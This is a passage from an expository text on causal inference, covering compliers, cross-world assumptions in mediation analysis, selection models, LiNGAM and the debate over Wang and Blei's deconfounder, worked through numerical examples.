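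If there are no defiers, the 10% who took the drug against instructions must be always-takers, and the 20% who refused it must be never-takers. That leaves 70% who are compliers. If we also assume that the instruction affects recovery only by changing who takes the drug, which economists call the exclusion restriction, it makes no difference to always-takers or never-takers. So the whole 14-point difference in recovery between the two arms (42% and 28%) comes from compliers, and the average effect on them is

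0.14 / 0.70 = 20 percentage points

The economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist published this result, known as the local average treatment effect, in 1994. It is "local" because it applies only to compliers, who may differ from everyone else. We also can't tell which patients are compliers, since a patient who was told to take the drug and did so could be an always-taker.

If 5% of patients are defiers, then compliers are 75% of patients, and the average effect on compliers could be anywhere from 12 to 25 points, depending on what the drug does to the defiers. Defiers are impossible if patients in the control arm can't get the drug. The assumption that there are no defiers is less secure in studies that use variation in judges' strictness as if it were random assignment, because a judge who is strict overall may be lenient about particular offences.

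The data provide a partial check, known as Pearl's instrumental inequality. Under the exclusion restriction, each patient has only one outcome with the drug. Patients who would take the drug and recover if told to take it therefore can't be the same people as those who would take the drug and not recover if told not to take it. The two shares can't total more than 100%, and in the table they total 41%. The same reasoning applies to the other combinations of instruction and outcome, and a total above 100% would mean that the exclusion restriction or the randomisation had failed.

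Unlike this check, a stricter version tests the assumption that there are no defiers. If there are none, everyone who takes the drug when told not to would also take it when told to, and would have the same outcome. The share of patients who take the drug and recover must then be at least as high in the first row of the table as in the second, and the same is true of the share who take it and don't recover. For patients who don't take the drug, both shares must be at least as high in the second row as in the first. The table passes this stricter check, but it could also have come from a trial in which 5% of patients were defiers.

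Researchers need similar groups when some patients die before the outcome of interest can be measured. Suppose recovery in the running trial means survival, and we want to know how the drug affects quality of life a year later. A direct comparison of survivors could make the drug look bad because it saved some very frail patients. A fairer comparison would include only people who would survive with or without the drug. Statisticians use the term "principal strata" for groups defined by what would happen under both treatments.

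If the drug never kills anyone (monotonicity), 21% of patients would survive with or without it. They make up all of the untreated survivors but only 43% of the treated ones (21/49), and we don't know which ones. Suppose quality-of-life scores among treated survivors are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The average treated score for patients who would survive either way could then be anywhere from 21 to 79. Without monotonicity, this group might not exist, since under model B no patient would survive both with and without the drug.

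### Giving one person both treatments

A crossover trial gives each patient both treatments in turn, which replaces the assumption about pairs with an assumption about time. Post, Zhan and van den Heuvel (2021), in *Individual causal effects from observational longitudinal studies with time-varying exposures*, state that the first treatment must not affect the second period and that each patient's potential outcomes must stay the same over time. The difference between a patient's outcomes in the two periods is then that patient's individual effect.

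A single crossover is misleading when patients' pain fluctuates between periods. Suppose that a drug lowers everyone's pain by exactly 2 points, and each patient's pain varies independently from one period to the next with a standard deviation of 4. The difference between a patient's treated and untreated periods then has a standard deviation of 5.7. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, 36% of patients will report more pain on the drug than off it, even though it helped all of them.

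Repeating the crossover helps separate real differences between patients from fluctuations. Let D₁ and D₂ be a patient's treated-minus-untreated differences in two rounds. If the effect is stable and the fluctuations are independent, then

Cov(D₁, D₂) = Var(τ)

In the pain example, the covariance would be zero, because a patient who seemed to do badly in the first round would be no more likely than anyone else to do badly in the second. A positive covariance would show that some patients consistently benefit more than others. N-of-1 trials, which repeat both treatments many times in one person, can estimate the treatment effect for that person more precisely.

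Antidepressants are hard to test with this design. Munkholm and colleagues note that depression fluctuates, the drugs can take weeks to work, their effects may persist, and withdrawal can be prolonged. If patients feel worse on placebo because they have just stopped the drug, the trial will make the drug look more helpful than it is. Giving patients the treatments in different orders and comparing the results can expose some of these problems.

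Post and colleagues extend the idea to people who go on and off a treatment outside a trial. Repeated measurements can reduce the uncertainty about the treatment's effect on a given person, but identifying that effect this way requires a cross-world assumption about the hidden traits that make people respond differently.

### Ruling out response types

Monotonicity works in the running trial because it removes one of the four response types. *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution* (Koch and Imai, 2026) gives a general condition under which removing types is enough. The condition applies to any finite number of treatments and outcomes, provided there is no unmeasured confounding.

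First, list the response types that remain possible. Then, for each pair of types, count the treatments under which they have the same outcome. With all four types from the running trial, the counts are:

| | Never recovers | Helped | Harmed | Always recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Helped | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always recovers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

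Koch and Imai prove that the data identify the joint distribution if and only if this matrix is invertible, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. Here it isn't invertible, because the "never" and "always" columns have the same sum as the "helped" and "harmed" columns. Swapping one pair for the other is how model A was turned into model B.

Removing any one of the four types makes the matrix invertible. The inverse then gives a share for each remaining type:

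| Type ruled out | Never recovers | Helped | Harmed | Always recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 51% | 28% | 0% | 21% |
| Always recovers | 30% | 49% | 21% | 0% |
| Helped | 79% | 0% | −28% | 49% |
| Never recovers | 0% | 79% | 51% | −30% |

Shares can't be negative, so the trial data rule out the assumptions in the last two rows. Koch and Imai prove that when the matrix is invertible, no stronger check is possible. If the calculated shares are all non-negative and reproduce the observed outcomes, at least one model satisfies the assumption and fits the data. The assumptions in the first two rows both pass, although one implies that 0% were harmed and the other 21%.

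Monotonicity stops being enough when the outcome has three or more levels. Suppose that patients can have no recovery, partial recovery or full recovery:

| | None | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Treated | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Even if the drug makes nobody worse, it could help anywhere from 20% to 40% of patients. If one patient goes from none to partial and another from partial to full, their combined results are the same as if the first had gone from none to full and the second had stayed at partial. The drug helps both patients in the first case but only one in the second.

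Some quantities are still identified. For example, the 30% of treated patients who had no recovery would also have had none without the drug, because we assumed that it made nobody worse. Koch and Imai show that an average over patients is identified exactly when we can write it as a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. This is the earlier subscript test, except that the sum has to be correct only for the response types that remain. In the running trial, the indicator for being helped normally depends on both outcomes jointly, but once we rule out harm it equals Y(1) − Y(0) for every patient.

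We can identify the whole joint distribution in the three-level example if we also assume that the drug improves nobody by more than one level. The share helped is then exactly 40%. The data could have refuted this assumption, for instance if the 50% with no recovery untreated and the share with full recovery under treatment had totalled more than 100%. They total 90%, so the data don't refute it. But the trial would have produced the same results if the drug had taken 20% of patients straight from no recovery to full recovery and had no effect on anyone else.

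## Independent error terms and effects that no experiment measures

When researchers rule out a response type, readers can see the assumption and dispute it. A structural causal model can contain a similar assumption that its diagram doesn't show: that the error terms of different equations are independent. This assumption rarely matters when we ask whether a treatment works, but it can determine the answer when we ask how the treatment works.

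Suppose the drug in the trial raises blood pressure as a side effect, and high blood pressure makes recovery less likely. The manufacturer wants to know how well patients would do on the drug if it didn't affect their blood pressure. A month into the trial, researchers measure everyone's blood pressure and record M = 1 if it is normal and M = 0 if it is high.

| | Share with normal pressure | Recovery if normal | Recovery if high | Recovery overall |
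|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 22.5% | 80% | 40% | 49% |
| Untreated | 50% | 28% | 14% | 21% |

We assume for now that within each arm nothing else affects both blood pressure and recovery. Then 80% is also the recovery rate we would see if everyone took the drug and we held everyone's blood pressure at normal.

### Treated, but with untreated blood pressure

M(1) and M(0) are the blood pressures a patient would have with and without the drug, and Y(x, m) is the outcome if we set treatment to x and blood pressure to m. A treated patient's ordinary outcome, Y(1), is then Y(1, M(1)). The manufacturer is asking about the mixed outcome described earlier, Y(1, M(0)).

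This mixed outcome splits the average effect in two:

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The direct effect compares drug and no drug while each patient keeps their untreated blood pressure. For the indirect effect, everyone takes the drug and only their blood pressure changes. James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed these effects in 1992, and Pearl developed them in 2001.

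No ordinary experiment produces Y(1, M(0)), because researchers can't observe a patient's untreated blood pressure once the patient has taken the drug. (They could measure it beforehand, if they were willing to assume that it would have stayed the same.)

An experiment that sets both treatment and blood pressure would measure a different effect, the controlled direct effect. In the example, the drug raises recovery by 52 points if everyone's pressure is held at normal and by 26 points if it is held high. Neither figure is the drug's effect when each patient keeps the pressure they would have without it.

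### The mediation formula

To calculate the recovery rate for the mixed outcome, we first divide patients by their untreated blood pressure:

P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = Σ_m P(Y(1, m) = 1 | M(0) = m) P(M(0) = m)

= Σ_m P(Y(1, m) = 1) P(M(0) = m)  **(cross-world step)**

= Σ_m P(Y = 1 | X = 1, M = m) P(M = m | X = 0)

The first line follows from the rules of probability, and the last line uses the coin toss and the absence of confounding within each arm. The second line drops the condition M(0) = m, which is allowed only if a patient's untreated blood pressure provides no information about how they would do on the drug at a given blood pressure. This is a cross-world assumption, because M(0) requires leaving the patient untreated and Y(1, m) requires treating them.

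The last line is Pearl's mediation formula. In the example it gives

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 60%

so the natural direct effect is 39 points (60 − 21) and the natural indirect effect is −11 points (49 − 60). An analyst would tell the manufacturer that the side effect costs 11 recoveries per 100 patients.

We could also have split the average effect the other way, by holding blood pressure at its treated value when measuring the direct effect. The same assumption then gives 32 points for the direct effect and −4 for the indirect effect. As Nabi and Benkeser (2026) explain in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, the two splits generally differ when treatment and mediator interact, as they do here. (A mediator is a variable, like blood pressure, through which a treatment has some of its effect.)

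Without the cross-world step, the recovery rate for the mixed outcome could be anything from 30% to 90%. Each rate in the table below is for treated patients.

| Model | Patients with normal untreated pressure: recovery if held normal / high | Patients with high untreated pressure: recovery if held normal / high | Recovery at own untreated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-world independence | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% | 60% |
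| Lowest | 60% / 80% | 100% / 0% | 30% |
| Highest | 100% / 0% | 60% / 80% | 90% |

The two groups are the same size, so every model gives average recovery rates of 80% at normal pressure and 40% at high pressure. An experiment that set both treatment and blood pressure therefore couldn't distinguish between the models. Yet the indirect effect ranges from +19 to −41 points across the models, so we don't know whether the drug's effect on blood pressure reduces recovery on balance.

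A gene could produce the highest figure. Suppose that half of patients carry it, and that without the drug, carriers have normal blood pressure and everyone else has high blood pressure. The drug removes the gene's effect on blood pressure but makes the gene affect recovery. Treated carriers recover only at normal pressure, while other treated patients are slightly more likely to recover at high pressure. The gene affects only blood pressure in the untreated arm and only recovery in the treated arm, so it doesn't confound the relationship between blood pressure and recovery in either arm.

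### Two readings of one diagram

The diagram for this example has arrows from X to M, from M to Y and from X to Y. The corresponding equations are

X = f_X(U_X)

M = f_M(X, U_M)

Y = f_Y(X, M, U_Y)

In Pearl's usual version of the model, the three error terms are also independent. This looks like the familiar assumption about errors in a regression. Wang and colleagues observe that statisticians new to causal models often consider it mild, though many of them consider the absence of unmeasured confounding a very strong assumption.

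An error term in a structural model contains more than the leftover scatter in a regression. Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020) show in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* that we can treat U_M as the pair of potential values M(0) and M(1), and U_Y as the four potential outcomes Y(0, 0), Y(0, 1), Y(1, 0) and Y(1, 1). If U_M and U_Y are independent, then M(0) is independent of Y(1, m), which is the cross-world step.

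Robins introduced a weaker model in 1986, called the "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph". It has the same equations and diagram, but assumes independence only between potential outcomes under the same treatment.

| | M(0) | M(1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Y(0, m)** | Independent in both models | Independent only in Pearl's |
| **Y(1, m)** | Independent only in Pearl's | Independent in both models |

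Thomas Richardson and Robins devised single-world intervention graphs to show what the weaker model assumes. To draw one, we split each variable we intend to set into two halves. The half for the value the variable would have taken naturally keeps the incoming arrows, and the half for the value we set keeps the outgoing arrows. We then relabel everything downstream as a potential outcome.

If we set treatment to 1 and blood pressure to m, the graph contains M(1), the patient's natural blood pressure on the drug, and Y(1, m). No path connects them except through values we have fixed, so they are independent. M(0) isn't in this graph, because a single graph never contains potential outcomes from conflicting treatments.

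Shpitser and colleagues describe experiments that could in principle check the weaker model. Researchers would give a patient the drug, measure their blood pressure and immediately set it to a chosen value. If M(1) and Y(1, m) are independent, the measured value won't predict recovery. Doctors can't reset blood pressure in an instant, so this test is fairly hypothetical. But it would measure both quantities in one treated patient, which no experiment can do for M(0) and Y(1, m).

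The two models give the same results for ordinary interventions, including everything the do-calculus can derive. They give different results for some counterfactuals, and Wang and colleagues note that algorithms for identifying counterfactuals from a graph, such as ID*, rely on independent errors. Even assuming independent errors doesn't identify the share of patients harmed in the running trial, because Y(0) and Y(1) depend on the same error term.

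### The charge and the replies

In *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) argue that the assumption of independent errors can't be tested and adds "superexponentially" many assumptions that most analyses don't need. They also object that it lets analysts identify quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could identify. They conclude that it "severs the connection between experimentation and causal inference".

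In the drug example, X has 2 possible values, M has 4 response types and Y has 16, which makes 128 combinations and so 127 free shares. With independent errors, only 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 shares are free. The weaker model leaves 113 free, so independent errors add 94 constraints to it. Shpitser and colleagues report a difference of 32,423 for four yes-or-no variables. The difference grows quickly because each new cause doubles the number of potential outcomes a variable has, and each new potential outcome doubles the number of response types.

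These totals overstate the problem with the assumption, since all 94 constraints follow from the single claim that the errors are independent. The more serious objection is that this claim can be false even when no experiment on the variables in the diagram would reveal it, as in the gene example.

One reply is that the error terms will be independent if the model includes every cause that two variables share. Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, explains that if the error terms stand for unmeasured causes, such a model leaves them with no common cause, so they will be uncorrelated. The gene is a common cause of blood pressure and recovery, even though it never affects both in the same arm, so a diagram without it is incomplete. A modeller who suspects such a gene can draw a two-headed arrow between M and Y.

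This reply explains what the assumption means and gives scientists something definite to look for. But it doesn't show that the list is complete, and nobody has a complete list of the causes of blood pressure. The two-headed arrow also can't represent doubt about the cross-world part alone, because it allows ordinary confounding within each arm as well. In the example, this widens the range for the mixed outcome from 30–90% to 0–100%.

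Pearl defends structural models on broader grounds. In *Causation and decision* (2022), Pearl replies to Dawid, who wants to do causal inference without counterfactuals. Pearl argues that people store causal knowledge as a record of which variables "listen to" which others. These relations are mathematical functions, and we can derive every counterfactual from them. Pearl warns that forbidding counterfactuals would rule out large parts of mediation analysis, along with questions about the probability of causation. Pearl also rejects the view that a cause must be something we can manipulate, since we say that the moon causes tides without imagining an experiment that moves the moon.

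Science does supply the mechanism in some cases, such as the tides. Physicists have tested the law of gravity in many other settings, so they can justify using it to calculate what the tides would do if the moon were elsewhere. Likewise, Shpitser and colleagues accept that independent errors arise naturally in a closed system, such as a simulation in which a programmer generates each variable with its own random draw. But a drug trial provides no such equations, and if an analyst assumes independent errors only because they are the default for this kind of model, the 60% figure comes from that default.

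Robins and Richardson's side doesn't forbid counterfactuals either. Shpitser and colleagues call the weaker model "ontologically liberal, but epistemologically conservative", because Y(1, M(0)) is well defined in it but not identified. Their criterion is that some possible experiment should be able to check each assumption. This is useful for deciding what a study has established, though it depends on which experiments we count as possible, and it leaves the manufacturer's question just as worth asking.

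### Splitting the drug in two

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, suggested making such a question testable by imagining the treatment divided into parts that researchers could give separately. Suppose our drug has two ingredients. One raises blood pressure and affects recovery only by doing so, while the other fights the disease and doesn't affect blood pressure. The original trial gave patients both ingredients or neither, but a four-arm trial could also give each on its own.

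| Ingredients | Share with normal pressure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 22.5% | 49% (observed) |
| Neither | 50% | 21% (observed) |
| Disease-fighting only | 50% (predicted) | 60% (predicted) |
| Pressure-raising only | 22.5% (predicted) | 17% (predicted) |

The third row describes the reformulated drug, so it is the one the manufacturer wants to know about. Researchers call the corresponding effects separable effects. The mediation formula still gives 60%, but under different assumptions. We now assume that each ingredient works only along its own path, and that recovery at a given blood pressure doesn't depend on whether the patient took the pressure-raising ingredient.

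The new arms would test these assumptions. If the gene from the earlier example existed, 90% of patients given only the disease-fighting ingredient would recover instead of 60%. All those with normal pressure would recover, compared with 80% when patients got both ingredients. So the four-arm trial could reveal a failure of the assumptions that no experiment on the undivided drug would detect.

Until somebody runs that trial, the 60% is a prediction that depends on the split being real. If one molecule both fights the disease and raises blood pressure, researchers cannot remove one effect by leaving out an ingredient. Nabi and Benkeser consider the approach reasonable in carefully engineered settings, such as vaccines with separate constituents for immunity and side effects, but more contentious elsewhere. They add that describing the components forces researchers to say what they want to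 know. According to *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022), separable effects have become popular in mediation analysis and in survival analysis with competing risks, where one event, such as death from another cause, prevents the event under study.

Another option is to use interventional effects, which replace M(0) with a random draw. Researchers would give everyone the drug and set each patient's blood pressure at random, with the same half-normal, half-high split as in untreated patients. An experiment could do this, at least in principle, and 60% would recover whichever of the three rival models was true.

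The random draw changes which effect is measured, because patients no longer keep their own untreated blood pressure. If the drug changed blood pressure only in patients whose recovery didn't depend on it, the drug would not affect anyone's recovery through blood pressure. Random draws could still show an indirect effect, because they could give the changed pressures to patients whose recovery does depend on blood pressure. Nabi and Benkeser also point out that doctors will rarely want to assign a mediator at random.

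### What researchers do now

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the field as roughly divided between "skeptics" and "advocates" of independent errors. The cross-world assumption is still in regular use. *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (2026) states it and calls it "a standard sufficient condition" for identifying natural direct effects. The paper defines the effect using each person's own untreated mediator value, but describes it as keeping the mediator at the *distribution* it would have had without treatment. That description better fits an effect defined by drawing the mediator value at random from that distribution. The two definitions give the same effect under the cross-world assumption, which makes them easy to confuse.

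Other assumptions can also identify mediation effects. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) stresses that cross-world independence isn't necessary. For example, if the drug's direct effect on each patient were the same at every blood pressure, an experiment that set blood pressure would measure that effect. The running example doesn't meet this condition, since the direct effect is 52 points at normal pressure and 26 at high pressure.

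*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) shows what the assumption contributes to a real result. It reanalyses a trial that randomly assigned infants at high risk of peanut allergy to eat or avoid peanuts. Among the 530 infants whose skin test was negative at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic at age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. Breum and colleagues asked how much of this 11.8-percentage-point difference came about through a change in the immune system, which they measured by whether the ratio of two antibodies was above average.

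| Assumptions | Direct effect of avoiding peanuts on allergy risk |
|---|---|
| All those needed for a single number | 6.6 points |
| Without the cross-world assumption | Just below zero to about 25 points |
| Random assignment only | −32 to +41 points |

Breum and colleagues take the second row as a sign that the antibody change doesn't explain the entire benefit. This evidence is weak, because the range includes zero, the value we would expect if the antibody change explained all of it. They also consider the second row optimistic, because complex biological and environmental factors probably affect both the antibodies and the allergy.

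They recommend reporting all three rows for a natural direct effect, but only the first and third for a separable effect, because they don't yet know how to calculate a range that relaxes only the assumption about components. They prove that the ranges for the two effects are identical when random assignment is the only assumption. Switching to separable effects therefore doesn't help with ordinary confounding, and they advise researchers to choose whichever effect is more interesting and easier to understand.

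Nabi and Benkeser look for conditions under which the mixed outcome would belong to a single world. They suppose that a marker, present before treatment and possibly hidden, determines what the mediator would be without treatment. In one of their examples, the treatment is a programme that chlorinates a community's water, the mediator is *E. coli* at the household tap, and the outcome is stomach illness. The marker is whether there is a source of faecal contamination upstream. If homes without such a source never have *E. coli* at the tap, and homes with one always do unless the water is chlorinated, then the marker equals M(0).

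Y(1, M(0)) is then the outcome with chlorination and with tap contamination set to match the marker. An experiment could produce this outcome if researchers could measure the marker and control tap contamination. They could also check the marker against the tap water in both arms of a trial. A single contaminated tap in a home with no upstream source would refute the first condition, and a clean tap in an unchlorinated home with a source would refute the second. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that such markers exist in most settings.

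## Unmeasured confounding and answers supplied by functional form

When people choose their own treatment, a hidden cause of both the choice and the outcome can leave even the average effect undetermined. Suppose researchers record how much people exercise (X) and how good their mood is (Y). Both measures are normally distributed and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a regression of Y on X has a slope of 0.5. Here are two models that fit:

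| Model | Exercise | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise improves mood | X = e₁ | Y = 0.5X + e₂ |
| Good health increases both | X = 0.71U + e₁ | Y = 0.71U + e₂ |

U is unmeasured health, a standard normal variable, and e₁ and e₂ are independent normal errors that bring the standard deviations of X and Y up to 1. If health drives both exercise and mood, it creates a correlation of 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5 (the exact loading is √0.5). Pairs of jointly normal variables with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 can differ only in their correlation, so the two models produce the same distribution of data. But getting everyone to exercise more would improve mood under one model and not change it under the other.

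Exercise and health could also both affect mood. If X = aU + e₁ and Y = bX + gU + e₂, the data require only that

b + ag = 0.5

This is one equation with three unknowns. For example, the effect b could be −1 if a were 0.9 and g were 1.67. Because b could be any number, the identified range is unbounded.

Ordinary regression returns 0.5 because it assumes that a or g is zero. Infinitely many combinations of a, b and g fit equally well, so a program that estimates all three together will report whichever one its starting values or a small penalty term lead it to. Researchers can also get a single answer by assuming a functional form, but this assumption is harder to notice because it looks like a technical detail.

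### Heckman's selection model

Economists who study wages see only the wages of people who work. Women who would earn little are more likely to stay out of work, so the wages of working women give a distorted picture of how education affects earning power. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated this as a problem of a missing variable in the regression and offered a simple way to fill it in. The model has two equations:

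wage = βx + ε

a woman works if γz + u > 0

Here x is education and z is whatever recorded information predicts who works. The errors ε and u are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A positive ρ means that women with unexpectedly high earning power are also unexpectedly likely to work. If u has a standard deviation of 1 and ε has a standard deviation of σ, normality implies that

average wage among workers = βx + ρσλ(γz)

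where λ(t) is the standard normal density at t divided by the cumulative probability up to t. It is large for women who seemed unlikely to work, because those who work anyway must have had a strong unrecorded reason. The analyst estimates γ from who works, calculates λ for each worker, and adds it to the wage regression as an extra variable.

This works best if z includes something that affects whether women work but not what they could earn, because women with the same education then have different values of λ. If z contains only education, λ is a curved function of education, and the regression can separate it from βx only by its curvature, which is slight. Between t = −1 and t = 1, λ falls from 1.53 to 0.29 and stays within about 0.11 of a straight line. The exact curve comes from the assumption of normal errors.

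The same approach can be used when people choose a treatment, since models of sample selection and of treatment effects are closely related, as Winship and Mare explain in *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (1992). Suppose half of a population chooses a treatment that does nothing, and the correlation between the errors is 0.5. The treated group will then do better by 0.8 standard deviations, purely because of who chose treatment. Without covariates, the model's estimate of this selection depends only on the shape of the outcome distribution in each group. These distributions will be slightly lopsided, with a skewness of +0.035 among the treated and −0.035 among the untreated, where a normal distribution has zero. A group needs about 19,000 people for a skewness that small to be two standard errors from zero.

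The treatment could raise outcomes by 0.8 standard deviations with no selection, if outcomes with and without treatment are naturally as skewed as the observed ones. This explanation would fit even unlimited data exactly, so only the assumption of normality excludes it.

Little (1985), in *A Note About Models for Selectivity Bias*, warned economists about relying on normality in this way. Copas and Li (1997), in *Inference for Non‐random Samples*, added a parameter to some simple models for how far a sample departs from randomness, and examined how conclusions change when that parameter is slightly above or below zero. Allowing for such departures weakened the evidence for treatment effects, sometimes substantially. Giampiero Marra later helped develop an approach that uses copulas to allow many other distributions. This avoids errors from wrongly assuming normality, but the analyst still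 has to choose a distribution.

These problems don't justify ignoring selection. Winship and Mare describe studies within colleges that found admission test scores barely predicted success. When researchers also modelled who applied, who got in and who enrolled, the scores strongly predicted graduation. Winship and Mare advise researchers to state their assumptions and present results from several methods.

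### Arrows from non-normal errors

In the exercise example, "mood increases exercise" would fit the data just as well because the errors are normal, so the data can't show the direction of cause and effect. Some causal discovery methods, which try to infer causal graphs from data, therefore rely on errors that are not normal. The best known is LiNGAM, which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues published in 2006.

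Suppose X is +1 or −1 according to a coin toss, a second coin sets an error e to +1 or −1, and Y = X + e. If we regress Y on X, the leftover error is just the second coin, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y, the slope is 0.5 and the leftovers look like this:

| X | e | Y | X − 0.5Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

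The leftovers depend on Y, because they are always zero when Y is 2 or −2 and never zero when Y is 0. No model of the form "X equals a multiple of Y plus an independent error" therefore fits, and the method gives X as the cause of Y. With normal errors, the leftovers would have been independent of the predictor in both directions.

But a model in which Y causes X fits perfectly if the error doesn't have to be additive. Let Y be 2, −2 or 0 with the probabilities in the table. When Y is 2 or −2, X takes the same sign, and when Y is 0, a coin flip decides the sign of X. This model gives exactly the same data, as does one in which a hidden cause sets both variables and neither affects the other. LiNGAM excludes these models by assuming that effects are linear, errors are additive and there are no hidden common causes. Those assumptions might be reasonable for electrical signals that add together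 in a circuit, but they are harder to defend for exercise and mood.

### The deconfounder

A more ambitious idea was to use the data to reconstruct the hidden confounder. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Yixin Wang and David Blei, 2018; journal version 2019) concerns studies of many treatments at once, such as genes or medicines. Its main case study estimated how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Certain actors appear more often in big-budget films, which also earn more, so a simple comparison would give those actors too much credit. But the budget should also affect which actors appear together, so cast lists should contain information about it.

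Wang and Blei's method, the deconfounder, has three steps:

1. Fit a factor model, which explains the pattern of causes (here, the cast lists) using a few hidden variables. Given those variables, the causes are independent of each other.
2. Estimate the hidden variables for each film and treat them as a "substitute confounder".
3. Estimate the effects of the causes while adjusting for the substitute.

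They said this needed "weaker assumptions than the classical approach requires", and that researchers could check whether the factor model fit. But they had to assume that no hidden confounder affects only one cause, because such a confounder would leave no trace in the pattern.

D'Amour (2019) replied with counterexamples in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*. In one, all the relations are linear and the errors are normal, as in the exercise example. The factor model can't determine the scale of the hidden variable, and D'Amour shows that models implying the same distribution of observed data can have effects of the opposite sign or nearly twice the true size. Adding causes doesn't necessarily narrow this range.

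In the other counterexample, the factor model works perfectly. Suppose we learn from it that half of all patients have a hidden trait, as do 80% of those who took a particular combination of drugs. We also observe that 60% of the patients on this combination recovered, but we don't know how the trait and recovery overlap. By the Fréchet bounds, between 40% and 60% of these patients both have the trait and recovered.

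| Have the trait and recovered | Recovery with the trait | Recovery without it | Recovery if everyone took the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 60% | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |

With enough treatments, the factor model can determine each patient's trait almost exactly, which removes the uncertainty about the overlap. It can do so only because patients with the trait take different combinations of treatments from patients without it. We therefore have no data on how patients without the trait would fare on combinations that only patients with it take. D'Amour proves that if there is confounding, identifying the effects requires assumptions about the functional form of the outcome.

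D'Amour also showed how a program can return a single estimate even when the data only narrow the effect to a range. In a simulation with 15,000 observations, changing a weak penalty term, of the kind programmers routinely add to keep estimates stable, moved the estimate to arbitrary places in the identified range. When D'Amour added two proxies for the hidden variable, the penalty made almost no difference.

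Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, disputed the reasoning behind the method by showing that causes can be independent of each other without being independent of the potential outcomes. In their simplest example, a separate coin flip decides whether a person receives each of two treatments. Let W be the outcome the person would have with neither treatment, and suppose that W is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The treatments are independent of each other, so a factor model finds nothing to adjust for. But W is 0 for everyone who receives neither treatment, while half of all people would have an outcome of 1 if nobody were treated.

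Wang and Blei had already answered an earlier critique from the same group in a reply that reuses the title *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), where they insisted that "There are no foundational errors; the premise is correct." *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020) responded to the new counterexamples by restating the assumptions. A variable that makes the causes independent must also, together with the recorded covariates, be enough to remove the confounding, and the causes must determine that variable exactly. The counterexamples violate these conditions. The paper added that the deconfounder is "not a turnkey solution" and that researchers should still try to measure confounders.

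Ogburn and colleagues agreed in an update that the restated assumptions remove confounding, but said they create a new problem. If the causes determine the substitute exactly, the substitute can't vary while the causes stay fixed, but some of the original theorems require it to. This is like asking for the average outcome among people for whom A = 1 and A² = 10.

Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) made the more practical criticism in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*. Since the substitute confounder is calculated from the causes, it contains no information that the causes don't. They proved that under the deconfounder's assumptions, including a growing number of causes that each confounder strongly affects, an ordinary regression that ignores confounding also approaches the right answer. They also repeated every deconfounder analysis with available data and found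 that the deconfounder did not consistently beat that regression.

When they returned to the film data, both methods estimated that the comic-book writer Stan Lee, who appears in Marvel films for about 200 seconds in total, multiplied revenue more than eightfold and contributed $15.5 billion. Adjusting for budget gave far more reasonable results. Budget is the kind of shared confounder that the deconfounder was supposed to reconstruct, so this failure is hard to explain away.

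Critics still saw value in the idea. In *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang called it an important contribution but agreed that it needs additional restrictions to identify effects. D'Amour suggested in *Comment* (2019) that it could be useful for sensitivity analysis.

Most later work adds the missing restrictions explicitly. *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2020) shows that assuming at least half of the confounded treatments have no effect can be enough to identify the effects. Suppose confounding shifts the estimated effects of five treatments by the same unknown amount, and the estimates are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. If most of the treatments do nothing, the shift must be 0.3, and the last treatment has an effect of 0.5. Without that assumption,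 the same estimates could come from five treatments that all work and no confounding. A geneticist may have good reason to think that most genes don't affect a given trait, but a doctor studying five medicines for the same illness probably has no good reason to think that most of them do nothing. *Simultaneous Estimation of Multiple Treatment Effects from Observational Studies* (2025) also relies on most effects being zero.

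*Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) still describes the deconfounder's identification results as debated, and offers a new result for hidden confounders with finitely many values. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) says such methods generally lack identification guarantees without restrictive extra conditions. In *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026) agree that having many causes helps but doesn't remove the need for structure. In data on Alzheimer's disease, their substitute confounder recovered much of the adjustment that spinal-fluid measurements would provide, which they could check because the dataset included those measurements.

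### A neural network for hidden causes

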